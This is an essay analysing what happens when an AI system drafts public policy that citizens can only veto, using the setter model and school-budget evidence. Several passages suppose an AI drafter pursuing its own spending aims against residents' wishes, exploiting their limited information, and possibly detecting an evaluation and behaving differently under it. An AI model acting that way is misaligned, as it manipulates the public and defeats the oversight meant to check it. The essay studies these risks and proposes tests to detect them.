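# The agenda-setting power of an AI that drafts policy when citizens can only veto it

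## An AI that writes policy and citizens who may only refuse it

Agenda-setting power is the influence that a person or body gains by deciding which proposals others get to vote on. Political economists have studied it mostly in legislatures, school districts and city halls, where one committee or official writes the proposal and everyone else can only accept or reject it. The same problem arises if an AI system writes public policy and citizens can only veto it. The system and whoever set its objective would then decide which policies the public may consider.

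Suppose a city has an AI system draft its yearly transport budget. Each autumn the system reviews traffic counts, ticket sales, repair records and residents' complaints, then writes a single budget for the coming year that divides the money among buses, roads and cycle lanes. Residents vote yes or no on the whole budget. They cannot strike out the cycle lanes, and the city council cannot propose an alternative. If a majority votes yes, the budget takes effect. If a majority votes no, last year's budget of €100 million runs for another year.

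The case for such a scheme is that the AI should design policy and the people who have to live with it should judge it. Designing a transport budget well is difficult, and an AI system that can test thousands of timetables against each other may come to do it better than any council. It is easier for residents to judge whether they can live with the result. The veto makes the scheme look safe even to someone who doubts the AI, because residents could refuse a bad budget and the worst outcome would be another year of the old one.

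Others have already made weaker versions of the argument. *AI-Generated Law Isn't Necessarily a Terrible Idea* appeared on the security writer Bruce Schneier's site. In *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*, McQue quotes the law professor Ryan Calo as saying that twenty-year-old interns write a lot of legislation and that AI might improve on some of them. Cary Coglianese, a professor of law and political science, tells her that language models cannot supply the policy judgement that makes a law effective or fair. His objection is to today's models, while the proposal is about future systems that would no longer have this limit. If such systems are never built, most of the reason for the scheme disappears.

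### The basic terms

The *drafter* is whoever writes the proposal. In the city, this means the AI system together with the people who set its objective, because a system told to shorten journeys will write a different budget from the same data than one told to save money. The *proposal* is the text that goes to the vote. A *veto* is the power to refuse a proposal but not to amend or replace it. The *default* is the policy that applies after a refusal, here last year's €100 million, so residents who vote no are choosing the default.

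A person's *ideal point* is the policy they like best. To keep the numbers simple, this example considers only the city's total budget, not how it is divided. Suppose five residents have ideal points of 80, 100, 120, 150 and 200 million. Their preferences have a *single peak* if each of them likes a budget less the further it moves from their ideal point in either direction. A resident whose ideal point is 120 then prefers 130 to 150, and 110 to 90. Some people's preferences have two peaks, such as those of someone who most wants a complete metro line, would settle for no metro, and likes half a metro least.

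The *median voter* is the resident with as many ideal points below hers as above it, here the one at 120. If each resident minds ten million too much as strongly as ten million too little, the median voter's choice wins any majority vote between two budgets. If the drafter proposes 130 against the default of 100, the median voter is 10 away from the proposal and 20 away from the default. She votes yes, as do the residents at 150 and 200, and the budget passes by three to two. If the drafter proposes 150 instead, she is 30 away from the proposal and 20 away from the default. She votes no, as do the residents at 80 and 100, and the budget fails by three to two. A drafter that wants a majority therefore needs to satisfy the median voter, and who that is depends only on how the residents' ideal points compare.

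This result holds only when the options lie on a single scale. If residents care about the split between buses and roads as well as the total, there may be no voter who holds the median position on both.

### Three ways to refuse

Citizen vetoes vary in strength. The city in the example holds a vote on every draft, as Switzerland does for amendments to its federal constitution. Every resident can vote, but the median voter among those who turn out decides the result, and her views may differ considerably from those of the city's median resident. Voting on one budget a year is manageable. If the AI also wrote parking rules, fares and construction permits, residents would face a ballot every week and most would stop reading the drafts.

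The city could instead hold a vote only if enough residents demand one. Ordinary Swiss federal laws, for example, take effect without a popular vote unless opponents collect 50,000 signatures within 100 days. This saves residents a great deal of attention by treating silence as approval. But a budget that closes two bus routes on the edge of town may seriously harm a few hundred people who could never gather enough signatures, and then the rest of the city never votes on it.

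The city could instead give the veto to a panel of residents, drawn by lot and paid to spend a week on the draft. Panel members can read the whole budget and question experts, which hardly any voters do. But a små panel may not reflect what residents as a whole would decide. If 60 per cent of residents would refuse a budget after studying it, a random panel of 25 that decides by majority would still approve it about 15 per cent of the time. With 101 members, the figure falls to about 2 per cent. Both figures assume that members vote as they would have voted alone, which a week of discussion makes unlikely. A panel also has fewer people to persuade or pressure than a citywide vote.

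### Authors and editors

In *Democracy, Electoral and Contestatory* (2000), the philosopher Philip Pettit distinguishes two sides of democracy, a distinction that can be used to describe what the residents have given up. People have *authorial* control when they decide what the law says, either directly or through elected representatives. They have *editorial* control when they can contest law that others have written, for instance before a court, a tribunal or an ombudsman. A newspaper editor can affect what appears in the paper without writing any of it, but she depends on what the writers send her.

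Pettit's model includes elections, and adds contestation because an elected majority can ignore people whose support it does not need. A veto-only arrangement keeps contestation but removes the authorial role that elections give citizens. Residents can stop a bad budget, but they cannot add a night bus that most of them want if the AI leaves it out of its drafts.

The veto also preserves only part of the editorial half. Contestation in Pettit's sense is open to a single person with a grievance, and somebody has to consider her reasons. If the new budget would close a wheelchair user's only accessible stop, she could argue her case before a tribunal, but in a citywide yes-or-no vote she has only one ballot and no one has to answer her. The majority's veto is stronger than her complaint in that it is final and needs no justification, but she holds that power only if many others agree with her.

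A defender of the scheme could say that residents still write policy indirectly, because they elect the council that sets the drafter's objective. This seems partly right, but how much it matters depends on how precisely the council can state the objective and how often it can revise it. A city that relies on the council in this way has also conceded that a veto alone was not enough. Whether a veto protects citizens from domination, which republicans like Pettit define as subjection to a power one does not control, is a separate question.

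### How far governments have gone

The most ambitious American plan is the US Department of Transportation's. The investigative newsroom ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the department intends to draft regulations with Gemini, Google's language model. At a demonstration for more than 100 employees in December 2025, the presenter claimed Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the writing. According to meeting notes that ProPublica reviewed, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and a rule need not be perfect or even very good. "We want good enough," he said. He wanted rules to go from idea to complete draft, ready for White House review, in 30 days. One staff member said the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which had not yet been published.

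One employee understood the plan to mean that staff would proofread. Justin Ubert, an official at the department's transit agency, predicted at another event that people would eventally fall back to overseeing exchanges between AI systems. *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026) concludes that the models are set to make the decisions. That goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because a person chose the topic at the demonstration, and one attendee recalled that the resulting document seemed to lack the text of the regulation itself.

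Ascher, a lawyer, is more convincing on the legal limits. An agency must normally publish its proposal, take public comments and justify the final rule, and a court can set the rule aside as "arbitrary and capricious". He thinks there are reasonable but untested arguments that an agency breaks the law if it rubber-stamps a model's output. In July, *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reported growing concern that AI could make agency decisions harder to explain and defend.

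Virginia, by contrast, started with existing rules. In July 2025, then-Governor Glenn Youngkin ordered all state agencies to use software from Vulcan Technologies, a start-up founded that year. According to McQue, the aim was to cut regulation by a third, and the software scans rules and guidance for passages that agencies could streamline. Vulcan says its platform can also generate proposed statutory or regulatory text with citations. McQue adds that no regulation limits the use of AI to write laws or requires a human to draft them.

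AI drafting has spread through Congress without a plan. *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Politico investigation, which found that congressional staff and outside groups now write bills with Claude and ChatGPT. A person who has advised the House Office of Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers turn members' ideas into bills, said that the lawyers spend longer repairing such bills than they would need to write them afresh. This claim comes from a single anonymous source, and nobody seems to have published timings. The pressure on the office is better documented. It had 78 attorneys in the first session of the current Congress, 58 per cent of them with less than ten years of service, and it prepared 30,494 bills in the 118th Congress, of which members introduced about a third. If the adviser is right, AI drafting has moved work to the people who check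 bills, and residents with only a yes-or-no vote would have to do that checking without a legal office to help them.

Other parliaments show a similar trend. *AI-written speeches are taking over politics* (The Economist) mentions an analysis that found AI text in a third of the laws proposed in Norway's legislature. *Are politicians allowed to use AI?* (LBC) reports a university study's estimate that nearly 10 per cent of Swedish parliamentary motions in the 2025–2026 session were written with AI help. These figures come from detecting a style of prose, so they do not show whether a member used a model to polish an idea they already had or to come up with one. In November 2026 the president of the European Parliament, Roberta Metsola, accepted that AI can help to draft amendments but told members that they remain personally responsible for every legislative decision (Kitson, 2026, *European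 Parliament President Metsola warns against using AI to draft laws*).

Many official projects keep AI further from writing policy. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, describes a British tool that sorted more than 50,000 consultation responses by theme in about two hours, an Italian Senate system that groups similar amendments, and a trial in New Zealand in which AI wrote first drafts of explanatory notes. These uses can still affect what ministers notice, but people decide what to propose.

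The United Arab Emirates has come closest to a system that starts the process itself. In April 2025 its Cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office and an AI system that would "regularly suggest updates" to the law and speed up lawmaking by as much as 70 per cent, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*. In September 2026 the Cabinet added an adviser made up of 32 AI assistants, which analyses policies and legislation and makes recommendations, according to Al Amir (2026), *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins*. The lawmaking system is unfinished. On 20 November 2026 the newspaper Al Bayan reported in *مريم الحمادي* (2026) that the government hopes to open it to public bodies, legislators and legal specialists in 2027. The system is supposed to use data that includes the public's views and court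 rulings to find gaps in the law and suggest drafts, which specialists will review.

Emirati officials insist that people stay in charge. Maryam Al Hammadi, the Cabinet's secretary-general, said during a panel discussion at Davos in January that authority "must always remain firmly human", according to the state news agency WAM (*Maryam Al Hammadi*, 2026). A government white paper introduced at the same meeting describes AI as an assistant and human judgement as the final authority (Nandkeolyar, *UAE introduces inaugural whitepaper on regulatory intelligence at Davos*).

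The head of the AI laboratory at Kazakhstan's parliament, the Qurultay, also says that AI does not determine the substance of policy, but the parliament's first experiment shows that this assurance may be hard to keep. In 2026 deputies used the parliament's own platform, AI-Quryltai, to help draft a bill on children's safety online. The bill's co-author credits AI-Quryltai with helping to develop the measures themselves, including parental controls on all platforms, according to Qazinform's *Kazakhstan drafts its first bill using AI-Quryltai platform*. The deputies reviewed and refined everything the system generated, and the bill then went to the government for review, according to Qazinform's *Qurultay drafts Kazakhstan's first AI-generated bill*.

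In all of these cases, a human official or an elected member still holds the right to propose, and none of these governments has paired AI drafting with a citizens' veto. But this legal right may matter less than it appears to, because a department remains the legal proposer even when its staff only proofread a draft in which a model chose nearly all the words.

### Two ways for the arrangement to fail

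Suppose the city makes its AI system the sole drafter of policy, and the system seeks a much larger transport budget than most residents want. It may be pursuing its own aims or those of the people who set its objective. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal's setter model, a standard tool for studying agenda control, was designed to show how much spending such a drafter can propose and still win approval.

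The drafter may also aim only to get its proposals approved. This could lead to bad policy, though it sounds harmless, even democratic, since the drafter would have no reason to want anything that residents don't. A proposal good enough to win a vote may not be good enough to run the buses. What would then go wrong with the city's transport?

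## How a sole proposer gains from a yes-or-no vote

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) developed the setter model for agencies that put their own budgets to a public vote. Economists at the time usually assumed that majority voting gives the median voter the budget she likes best. Romer and Rosenthal argued that this result depends on competition between proposals, and that in many places a single agency decides what goes on the ballot.

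### Competing proposals and a single one

Suppose the city's possible budgets range from 0 to 100, and five residents have ideal points of 20, 35, 50, 65 and 90. If two candidates for mayor compete by promising budgets, one who promises 70 will lose to one who promises 60, because the residents at 20, 35 and 50 all prefer 60. A promise of 60 would lose to 55 for the same reason. Nobody can beat a candidate who promises 50, the median voter's ideal point.

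Now one agency, the setter, replaces the candidates. Only the setter can make a proposal, and it makes just one. The law fixes the default, so the setter cannot change what happens if voters refuse. Every voter has single-peaked preferences, turns out, understands both options and votes for the one she prefers. The setter knows these preferences. Because there is only one vote, a voter cannot refuse 70 in the hope that the setter will then propose 50.

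Romer and Rosenthal also assume that the setter wants the largest budget it can get, an idea they took from the economist William Niskanen's work on bureaucracies. A setter can want this in good faith. A school superintendent may believe that schooling matters a great deal to the town and ask for more money than most parents would choose to spend.

### How far the setter can go

Let m be the median voter's ideal point, s the setter's ideal point and q the default. Suppose the median voter wants more than the default and the setter wants more still, so q < m < s. Suppose also that preferences are symmetric, as in the earlier transport example.

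The default lies m − q below the median voter's ideal point, so she will accept any increase that takes the budget no more than m − q above that point. The highest budget she will accept is m + (m − q), or 2m − q.

The median voter's vote settles the result. A voter choosing between the default and a larger budget is indifferent if her ideal point lies exactly halfway between them, and she votes yes if it is higher. When the proposal is 2m − q, the halfway point is m, so everyone above the median votes yes. The median voter does too, since Romer and Rosenthal assume that indifferent voters approve. (If she didn't, the setter could win her over by asking for slightly less.) If the setter asks for more than 2m − q, the halfway point moves above m, the median voter joins everyone below her in voting no, and the budget fails.

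A setter whose own ideal point lies below this limit has no reason to go all the way to it. The result is therefore:

proposal = the smaller of s and 2m − q

If m = 50, s = 90 and q = 30, the limit is 2 × 50 − 30 = 70. This is less than the 90 the setter wants, so the setter proposes 70. The median voter is 20 away from both the proposal and the default, so she is no better off with the new budget than with the old one, even though it is more than twice as large. The residents at 20 and 35 are worse off, and those at 65 and 90 are better off.

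A majority would also vote to cut the approved budget of 70. The residents at 20, 35 and 50 all prefer 50 to 70, and would win three votes to two if anyone could put 50 on the ballot. With the city's own figures, a default of €100 million and a median ideal point of €120 million, the same formula lets the drafter ask for up to €140 million.

The veto gives some protection, because a majority will never approve a budget that the median voter likes less than the default, whatever the setter wants. Setters with ideal points of 75 and 100 would both have to stop at 70, so on a single scale, with informed voters, a drafter with extreme aims can do no more damage than one whose ideal point is only slightly above that limit. This seems to me the best argument for the scheme that can be drawn from the model, though the veto protects only the median voter, and only against outcomes worse than the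 default.

A different default can leave the setter with nothing to gain. Let q be 60, with m still at 50 and s at 90. The median voter already gets more than she wants, so she will refuse any increase. Budgets between 40 and 60 would pass, but the setter has no reason to propose a cut. It either makes no proposal or makes one that fails, so the default of 60 stands and the residents still do not get 50.

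### The bridge

Romer and Rosenthal's example is a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. Building the new one means tearing down the old one, and a special tax will pay for it. The department wants to spend as much as it can, but a majority of the three voters must approve its plan.

Their example is a graph without figures, so the figures here are invented. Suppose three voters would most like to spend 4, 6 and 8 million on a new bridge. The old bridge is so bad that at least two of them would rather spend 10 million than keep it, but no higher amount would win a majority. The department proposes 10 million and wins. All three voters, including the one who wanted the most expensive bridge, would rather spend 8 million than 10 million, but voting against the plan would leave them with the old bridge.

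All the voters regret the result in this way only if the setter always wants more. If the voter who wants the most wrote the proposal instead, she would ask for her preferred 8 million, and the other two would still pay more than they wanted.

In the model, voters will accept a more expensive replacement when the old bridge is worse, so the proposer can get a larger one approved. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the old bridge's condition affects whether to replace it, but not how large the new one should be.

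The example also shows that a drafter could misjudge what will pass if it looks only for the resident with the middle ideal point, who may not be the one it has to satisfy. The formula 2m − q no longer applies, because the old bridge is not a point on the scale of spending on a new one. Someone who would like a cheap new bridge may accept a very expensive one if she is afraid of the old one. In Romer and Rosenthal's graph, each of the three voters is decisive for some condition of the old bridge.

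### School budgets in Oregon

Oregon's school funding rule offered a good test. Districts could raise a certain amount each year without a vote, but needed voters' approval for anything above it. This default was based on what the district had spent in 1916, plus 6 per cent for each year since. Some districts therefore had ample defaults and others had almost nothing, for reasons no current school board controlled. If boards gave the median voter what she wanted, the default should have made no difference to spending.

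Filimon, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *Asymmetric information and agenda control*, developed the spending equation for this test. Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, extended it to 111 Oregon districts for the school year 1971–72 and obtained very similar estimates. They estimated that rejecting a proposal would threaten to close the schools if default spending was below $211 per student. The average first proposal was $957. After allowing for income, the tax cost to households and the number of students per family, they estimated that districts just below the threshold proposed spending about 14.3 per cent more than districts just above it.

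That difference is substantial but imprecise. Given the standard error, it could be anywhere between about 4 and 25 per cent. Districts with low defaults may also have differed in other ways. A town that grew quickly after 1916 would have had a small base for its many new students, and its newcomers may have cared more about schools. The study's controls account for some of these differences, but probably not all.

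Their other finding, more troubling for anyone who relies on a veto, is that voters behaved almost as if state aid to their schools did not exist. This aid averaged $229 per student and would have remained available after a refusal, so voters thought the default was worse than it was. The average grant alone exceeded $211, so if voters had known about it, hardly any district could have threatened them with closed schools. Ladha and colleagues also estimated that each dollar of aid added about a dollar to spending instead of lowering local taxes, which raised proposals by roughly 30 per cent.

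Later evidence from Oregon supports the claim about the threat more clearly than the claim about aid. *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, which covers votes between 1981 and 1986, reports that large districts used low defaults and the implied threat of closure to get more spending than voters wanted, but that they also used state aid to replace local taxes almost dollar for dollar. *The twilight of the setter?*, by Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, found that boards lost much of their leverage after Oregon gave them a higher default in 1987.

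Some districts resembled the example with a default of 60. In Portland the default was so high that the board usually held no vote. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley (1987) report in *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions* that the Oregon districts that held no referendum spent, as a group, over 99 per cent of what the default allowed. If those boards had wanted only what the median voter wanted, at least some would presumably have spent less.

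The results fit poorly with the assumption that setters know what voters will accept. A setter with full knowledge would never lose a vote it chose to hold, but 42 of the 111 districts lost their first vote.

### Large and small districts in New York

Romer and colleagues then studied 544 New York school districts outside the cities, all of which had to put their budgets to a vote, in the school year 1975–76. If residents rejected the budget, the district could adopt a "contingency" budget that kept the schools open but might cut activities such as sports. Residents therefore risked less by voting no than they did in Oregon.

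This time the researchers used the size of the majority to infer what boards wanted. A board that asks for as much as it can get leaves the median voter almost indifferent, so its budgets should pass narrowly. A board that proposes the median voter's ideal point should often win easily. If the default is 30 and the median voter's ideal point is 50, everyone with an ideal point above 40 would support a budget of 50, while only those at 50 or above would support 70.

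| Students in the district | Districts | Average yes vote, first try | Budgets that failed, first try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3,000 | 362 | 63.9% | 75 (21%) |
| 3,000 to 6,000 | 111 | 55.0% | 34 (31%) |
| Over 6,000 | 71 | 49.9% | 33 (46%) |

On this evidence, large districts seemed to maximise their budgets and small ones did not. Romer and colleagues estimated that a district with 10,000 students would spend 9.6 per cent more per student than an otherwise similar district with 1,000. Districts that asked for unusually large budgets tended to get fewer yes votes. An average district that raised its spending by 11 per cent could expect its yes vote to fall from 53.4 to 49.8 per cent, enough to lose.

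But votes in large districts may also be close because people there disagree more about how much to spend, so that even the median voter's favourite budget would face more opposition. When Romer and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations, they concluded that district size mainly reflected this disagreement. They could not measure the default in districts that passed their budgets, so they could not directly check whether a worse default led to higher spending. They called their results suggestive, which seems right.

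Even so, disagreement alone does not easily explain an average yes vote so close to 50 per cent. Boards that sought the median voter's ideal budget would get that result only if their defaults were also very close to that ideal. When districts of any size tried again after losing, the average yes vote was again close to 50 per cent. This looks more like boards asking for as much as voters would accept than boards correcting an honest mistake.

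### School bonds since the 1990s

More recent studies look at bonds, which districts use to borrow money for buildings. In 2000 California voters lowered the majority that a school bond needs from two-thirds to 55 per cent. *Relaxing Electoral Constraints in Local Education Funding* reports that the lower requirement led to larger proposals with less support from voters, and that approved spending doubled. The districts seem to have responded by asking for more, as the setter model predicts, rather than making the same proposals and getting more of them passed.

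Romer and colleagues had simulated the opposite change for New York's school budgets. They estimated that raising the requirement from a simple majority to 60 per cent would cut average spending by about 5 per cent, and raising it to two-thirds would cut spending by about 9 per cent. Districts whose budgets already passed easily would hardly have to change them. These estimates assume that voters and school boards would otherwise behave as before.

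It is less clear which voters a district has to win over. *Is the Median Voter Decisive?* used two Californian referendums on lowering the majority needed to pass school bonds and concluded that, under simple majority rule, the decisive voter has an income below the median. This could happen if poorer and richer voters sided against those in the middle. The finding is a reason not to use the household with the median income as a stand-in for the median voter, but it does not refute the setter model, which concerns ideal points rather than incomes.

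The largest study so far, which is still in progress, is *How Political Institutions Shape Education Spending* (Biasi, Lafortune and Schönholzer, 2025). It covers 7,511 bond referendums from 2,684 districts in eight states between 1995 and 2017. About 73 per cent of the bonds passed. The study uses the ballot texts to classify the projects as upgrades such as sports facilities, basic infrastructure such as roofs and plumbing, or extra capacity such as classrooms.

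They then assumed that districts act as setters and estimated what districts and voters wanted. Voters preferred more classroom space, while districts preferred upgrades. A district can therefore use its position to influence both how much it borrows and what the money buys. In the city, a drafter could similarly keep the total acceptable but spend more of it on a showpiece tram station than residents would like.

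Biasi and colleagues assume that districts are agenda setters, so their estimates cannot prove it. As a partial check, a simpler comparison with states that kept their rules gave a slightly smaller effect of California's rule change than the model did. Milyo (2025), commenting on the study, noted that voting rules had varied little within states and that few states had the necessary data from before 2000. I put more weight on the finding that proposals grew after the change than on the precise estimates of what each side wanted.

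### What the model does not show

A sole proposer isn't necessarily harmful. If the setter's ideal point is 50, the same as the median voter's, it proposes 50, and residents get what competition would have given them. If the setter's ideal point is 60, it proposes 60, and the median voter is still better off than under the default of 30. The harm depends on how far the setter's ideal point is from the median voter's, up to the limit that the default sets.

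The median voter may also be wrong about what is good for the city. Biasi and colleagues estimate that student achievement in California would have grown 19 per cent less if the two-thirds rule had stayed in place, while house prices would have grown about as much as they did. If they are right, the districts spent at least some of the extra money well. The model predicts how far an outcome can move from the median voter's ideal point, but it doesn't measure how bad that outcome is.

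Romer and Rosenthal themselves saw advantages in controlled agendas. In the bridge example, if the old bridge is mediocre but usable and anyone may make a proposal, two voters may prefer the old bridge to the middle voter's favourite plan, while another pair prefers some different plan to the old bridge. Majority votes can then cycle, with every option losing to some other. A single yes-or-no vote always produces a decision. It also takes little effort, since nobody has to organise a contest between plans, although Romer and Rosenthal remark that the same is true of dictatorship.

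They left open what would happen if rivals could compete for the right to propose. Spending might then fall from the monopoly setter's level to the median voter's ideal point, or the setter might keep some of its advantage.

### A school board and an AI drafter

Rosenthal (1990) later acknowledged in *The Setter Model* that the model places "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. A prediction requires knowing what the setter and the voters want, what the rules are, how people vote and what everyone knows. Oregon's school boards met some of these conditions well, but an AI drafter would meet a different set of them.

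A superintendent probably wants more money for schools. An AI drafter's ideal point depends on the objective its makers gave it and on how the system acts on that objective, so there may be no good reason to place it above or below the median voter's. Residents could be just as uncertain. Lupia (1992) modelled voters who do not know what a proposer wants but can take cues from credible endorsements. A resident may know from experience what the teachers' union or the chamber of commerce tends to support, but she would have little such experience with a new AI system.

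Voters can remove an elected school board, but the basic model does not include this threat. The threat may be weaker than it sounds, because the people willing to spend time and money on a school board campaign are often those who care most about school spending. With an AI drafter, the corresponding threat would be to remove the people who set its objective.

A single scale suits a school budget better than it would suit most of what an AI might write. Residents can rank school budgets from too small to too large, but they can't rank packages of fares, parking rules and road closures that way. The default would differ too, because an AI that wrote last year's transport budget also wrote the default for this year's vote, whereas no modern school board had any part in the 1916 spending that Oregon's default was based on.

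An AI drafter might also know far more than residents about what would follow a refusal. The Oregon voters who overlooked state aid could at least read their budget in an evening. *Monopoly Agenda Control and Asymmetric Information* (Banks 1990) extends the model to a setter that alone knows what would happen if the vote failed. Voters in this version can treat the proposal as evidence. If the city's drafter asks for a surprisingly large budget, residents have to consider whether the request reflects the state of the buses or how much the drafter thinks it can get.

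An AI system would most plausibly fit the model better than a school board in its knowledge of the voters. Boards lost 38 per cent of their first votes in the Oregon sample and 26 per cent in New York, and in Oregon they showed little sign of learning from defeat. Of the 42 Oregon districts that lost their first vote, 16 put the same proposal to voters again and three asked for slightly more. A system that could learn from surveys, complaints and years of past results might predict the vote much more accurately. Residents would refuse fewer budgets, but a system that aimed for higher spending than they preferred could also propose an amount closer to the most they would accept.

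## Drafting in anticipation of a veto

Suppose a city's AI system has written the transport budget for ten years and residents have approved it every time. That voting record is equally consistent with a supporter's claim that the system predicts what residents would refuse and leaves it out, and with a critic's claim that residents approve whatever the system gives them.

### The rule of anticipated reactions

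The supporter's account describes what the political scientist Carl Friedrich, in the 1930s, called the rule of anticipated reactions. He observed that most influence produces no visible change of course, because people foresee how others would react and adjust beforehand.

One of Friedrich's examples was Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior official at the British Foreign Office. When asked how much public opinion influenced foreign policy, Crowe could name only one case in which it had forced the Foreign Office to change its policy, a dispute over Venezuela. Friedrich thought Crowe had missed most of the influence. Officials discussed almost daily how Parliament and the public would react to a move, and because they usually guessed right, they seldom had to reverse one.

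Friedrich did not think such influence was always good. Before the First World War, the foreign secretary, Grey, believed that the cabinet would have to resign if it announced that it would fight alongside France and Russia. Friedrich called the resulting hesitation fatal. An AI drafter could similarly leave a necessary fare rise out of every budget because it expects residents to refuse one. If it has misjudged them, it will have withheld a rise that they would have accepted.

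Friedrich's rule also requires some visible evidence. He inferred widespread influence from at least one case in which somebody had forced a reversal, as the public had over Venezuela. A city with no refusals in ten years has no such case from which to infer influence.

### Why this influence is hard to measure

*Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* quotes Robert Dahl's definition, that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Dahl also required A to take some positive action and to have a demonstrable connection with B. Nagel (1968), in *Some questions about the concept of power*, objected that these conditions exclude anticipated reactions. Residents who have never opposed a budget have taken no positive action, so they would seem to have no power over the drafter, even if their expected vote determines every line.

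Herbert Simon, who wrote about measuring political power in the 1950s, saw that anticipation also makes it harder to tell a cause from its effect. Researchers normally expect the cause to come first. Here the draft comes before the vote, but the drafter's forecast of the vote shaped the draft. If the forecast is always right, researchers can't tell from the order of events who influenced whom. Mistaken forecasts are more useful to them because residents then have to react openly.

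Nagel wanted to change the definition of power so that it covered anticipated reactions directly. He later proposed that power is a causal connection between what a person wants to happen and what does happen. On that view, residents have power over the budget if the drafter would have written a different one had they wanted something different, even if they never voted no. To show that they have this power, someone has to find out what the drafter would have written if residents had wanted something else.

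### What a veto that nobody uses can mean

Cameron and McCarty (2004) conclude in *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* that how often a veto is used shows nothing about how much power it gives. They apply the setter model to the US Congress, which proposes laws, and the president, who can veto them. If both sides know each other's preferences, Congress never passes a bill that will fail, so vetoes never happen, but the president's power to veto still moves policy towards what the president wants.

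In the earlier example, the median ideal point was 50 and the default was 30, so a drafter that wanted 90 could get no more than 70 past the veto. If voters could not tell a budget of 90 from one of 70, the drafter would propose 90 and win. The veto lowers the budget by 20 in the first case and has no effect in the second, though voters never refuse a budget in either.

Residents may also be lucky. *power and luck* (2012) discusses an argument by the philosopher Brian Barry, who defined luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying and measured power by how much opposition a person can overcome. If the drafter's ideal point happens to be 50, the residents get their favourite budget whether or not they vote, but only until someone changes the drafter's objective.

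An AI drafter allows a test that nobody could have run on the Foreign Office. The city could ask the same system for two budgets from the same data, telling it once that residents will vote on the draft and once that the draft will take effect without a vote. If the first budget is 70 and the second is 90, the expected vote has lowered the budget by 20. The result would be harder to interpret if both budgets were 70. The system might have detected the test, or years of training on past votes might have taught it to stay within the residents' limits under either instruction.

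Even a large difference between the two drafts would show only that the drafter expects residents to notice a bad budget. The city could use a panel of residents to test whether they actually can. An auditor would give the panel some sound budgets and some with hidden faults, such as a route closure in an appendix or a repair bill moved to the following year. If the panel approved both kinds equally often, its approval would offer no protection against those faults. The test would probably overstate how well the veto works, since people who know that an auditor may be checking on them read more carefully than ordinary voters.

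The city could also check whether drafts change when opinion does. If the median voter's ideal point rises from 50 to 55, the most she will accept rises from 70 to 80, and a drafter that wants 90 should propose more. If drafts followed opinion closely on fares, which everyone pays, but not on bridge maintenance, that would suggest that the veto works only on issues residents pay attention to.

Cameron and McCarty propose a historical test of this sort. Some scholars believe that early American presidents used the veto only to protect the Constitution. If they are right, Congress should have passed more laws that presidents disliked in that period than it did after presidents began to veto bills on policy grounds. Cameron and McCarty acknowledge that the comparison works only if the existing laws that Congress wanted to change were similar in both periods.

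### How uncertainty protects voters

So far the drafter has known exactly what the median voter will accept. Now suppose it knows only that her ideal point, m, is equally likely to be anywhere from 40 to 60. The default is still 30, and the drafter wants the highest budget it can get, up to 90.

The example measures gains as distance on the scale, so the drafter gains 30 if the budget rises from 30 to 60. The median voter gains if the new budget is closer to her ideal point than the default was. The setter model's assumptions about voters and the single vote still apply. The drafter cares only about its average gain, not how much the gain might vary.

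Let b be the budget that the drafter proposes. By the formula from the setter model, it passes if b is no more than 2m − 30, which means that m must be at least (b + 30)/2. A budget of 50 or less always passes. For budgets between 50 and 90, the chance of passing is the share of the range from 40 to 60 that lies above (b + 30)/2:

chance of passing = (60 − (b + 30)/2) / 20 = (90 − b)/40

The drafter gains b − 30 if the budget passes and nothing if it fails, so:

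expected gain = (b − 30) × (90 − b)/40

Since b − 30 and 90 − b add up to 60, their product is largest when they are equal, at b = 60. The drafter therefore proposes 60. The budget passes three times in four, so the drafter's expected gain is 30 × 0.75 = 22.5. Proposing 50 would give it a certain gain of 20, which is slightly less.

The median voter accepts a budget of 60 if her ideal point, m, is at least 45. The default is m − 30 away from her ideal point and the new budget is 60 − m away, so she gains (m − 30) − (60 − m), or 2m − 90. This gain rises steadily from 0 when m is 45 to 30 when m is 60, an average of 15. Since the budget passes three times in four, her expected gain is 11.25.

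Suppose the drafter knows m exactly. It proposes 2m − 30, which always passes. Its gain is 2m − 60, which averages 40 because m averages 50. As in the earlier example, the median voter gains nothing.

If the drafter knows only, from a survey, whether m lies between 40 and 50 or between 50 and 60, it does best to propose the highest budget that is certain to pass. That budget is 50 if m is in the lower range and 70 if m is in the upper range. The same reasoning applies if a better survey narrows m to a range of 5.

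| What the drafter knows about m | What it proposes | Chance of passing | Drafter's expected gain | Median voter's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 40 and 60 | 60 | 75% | 22.5 | 11.25 |
| Which half of that range | 50 or 70 | 100% | 30 | 10 |
| Which quarter of that range | 50, 60, 70 or 80 | 100% | 35 | 5 |
| Its exact position | 2m − 30 | 100% | 40 | 0 |

The first survey does the median voter little harm. It lets the drafter ask for more when she wants more, but it also helps the drafter avoid proposals she would reject. Without the survey, a median voter at 44 rejects a proposal of 60 and keeps the default of 30, although both she and the drafter would have preferred 50 to 30.

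After that, every improvement in the drafter's knowledge reduces her gain, which falls from 10 to nothing while the approval rate stays at 100 per cent. A city that judged its drafter by how often residents approved its budgets would not notice the loss.

### Veto threats and bluffs

Citizens could try to influence the draft before it reaches the ballot by saying what they would refuse. Charles Cameron's *Veto Bargaining* (2000) considers why such threats should ever work between a president and Congress, and points out that a president may threaten to veto a bill he would accept.

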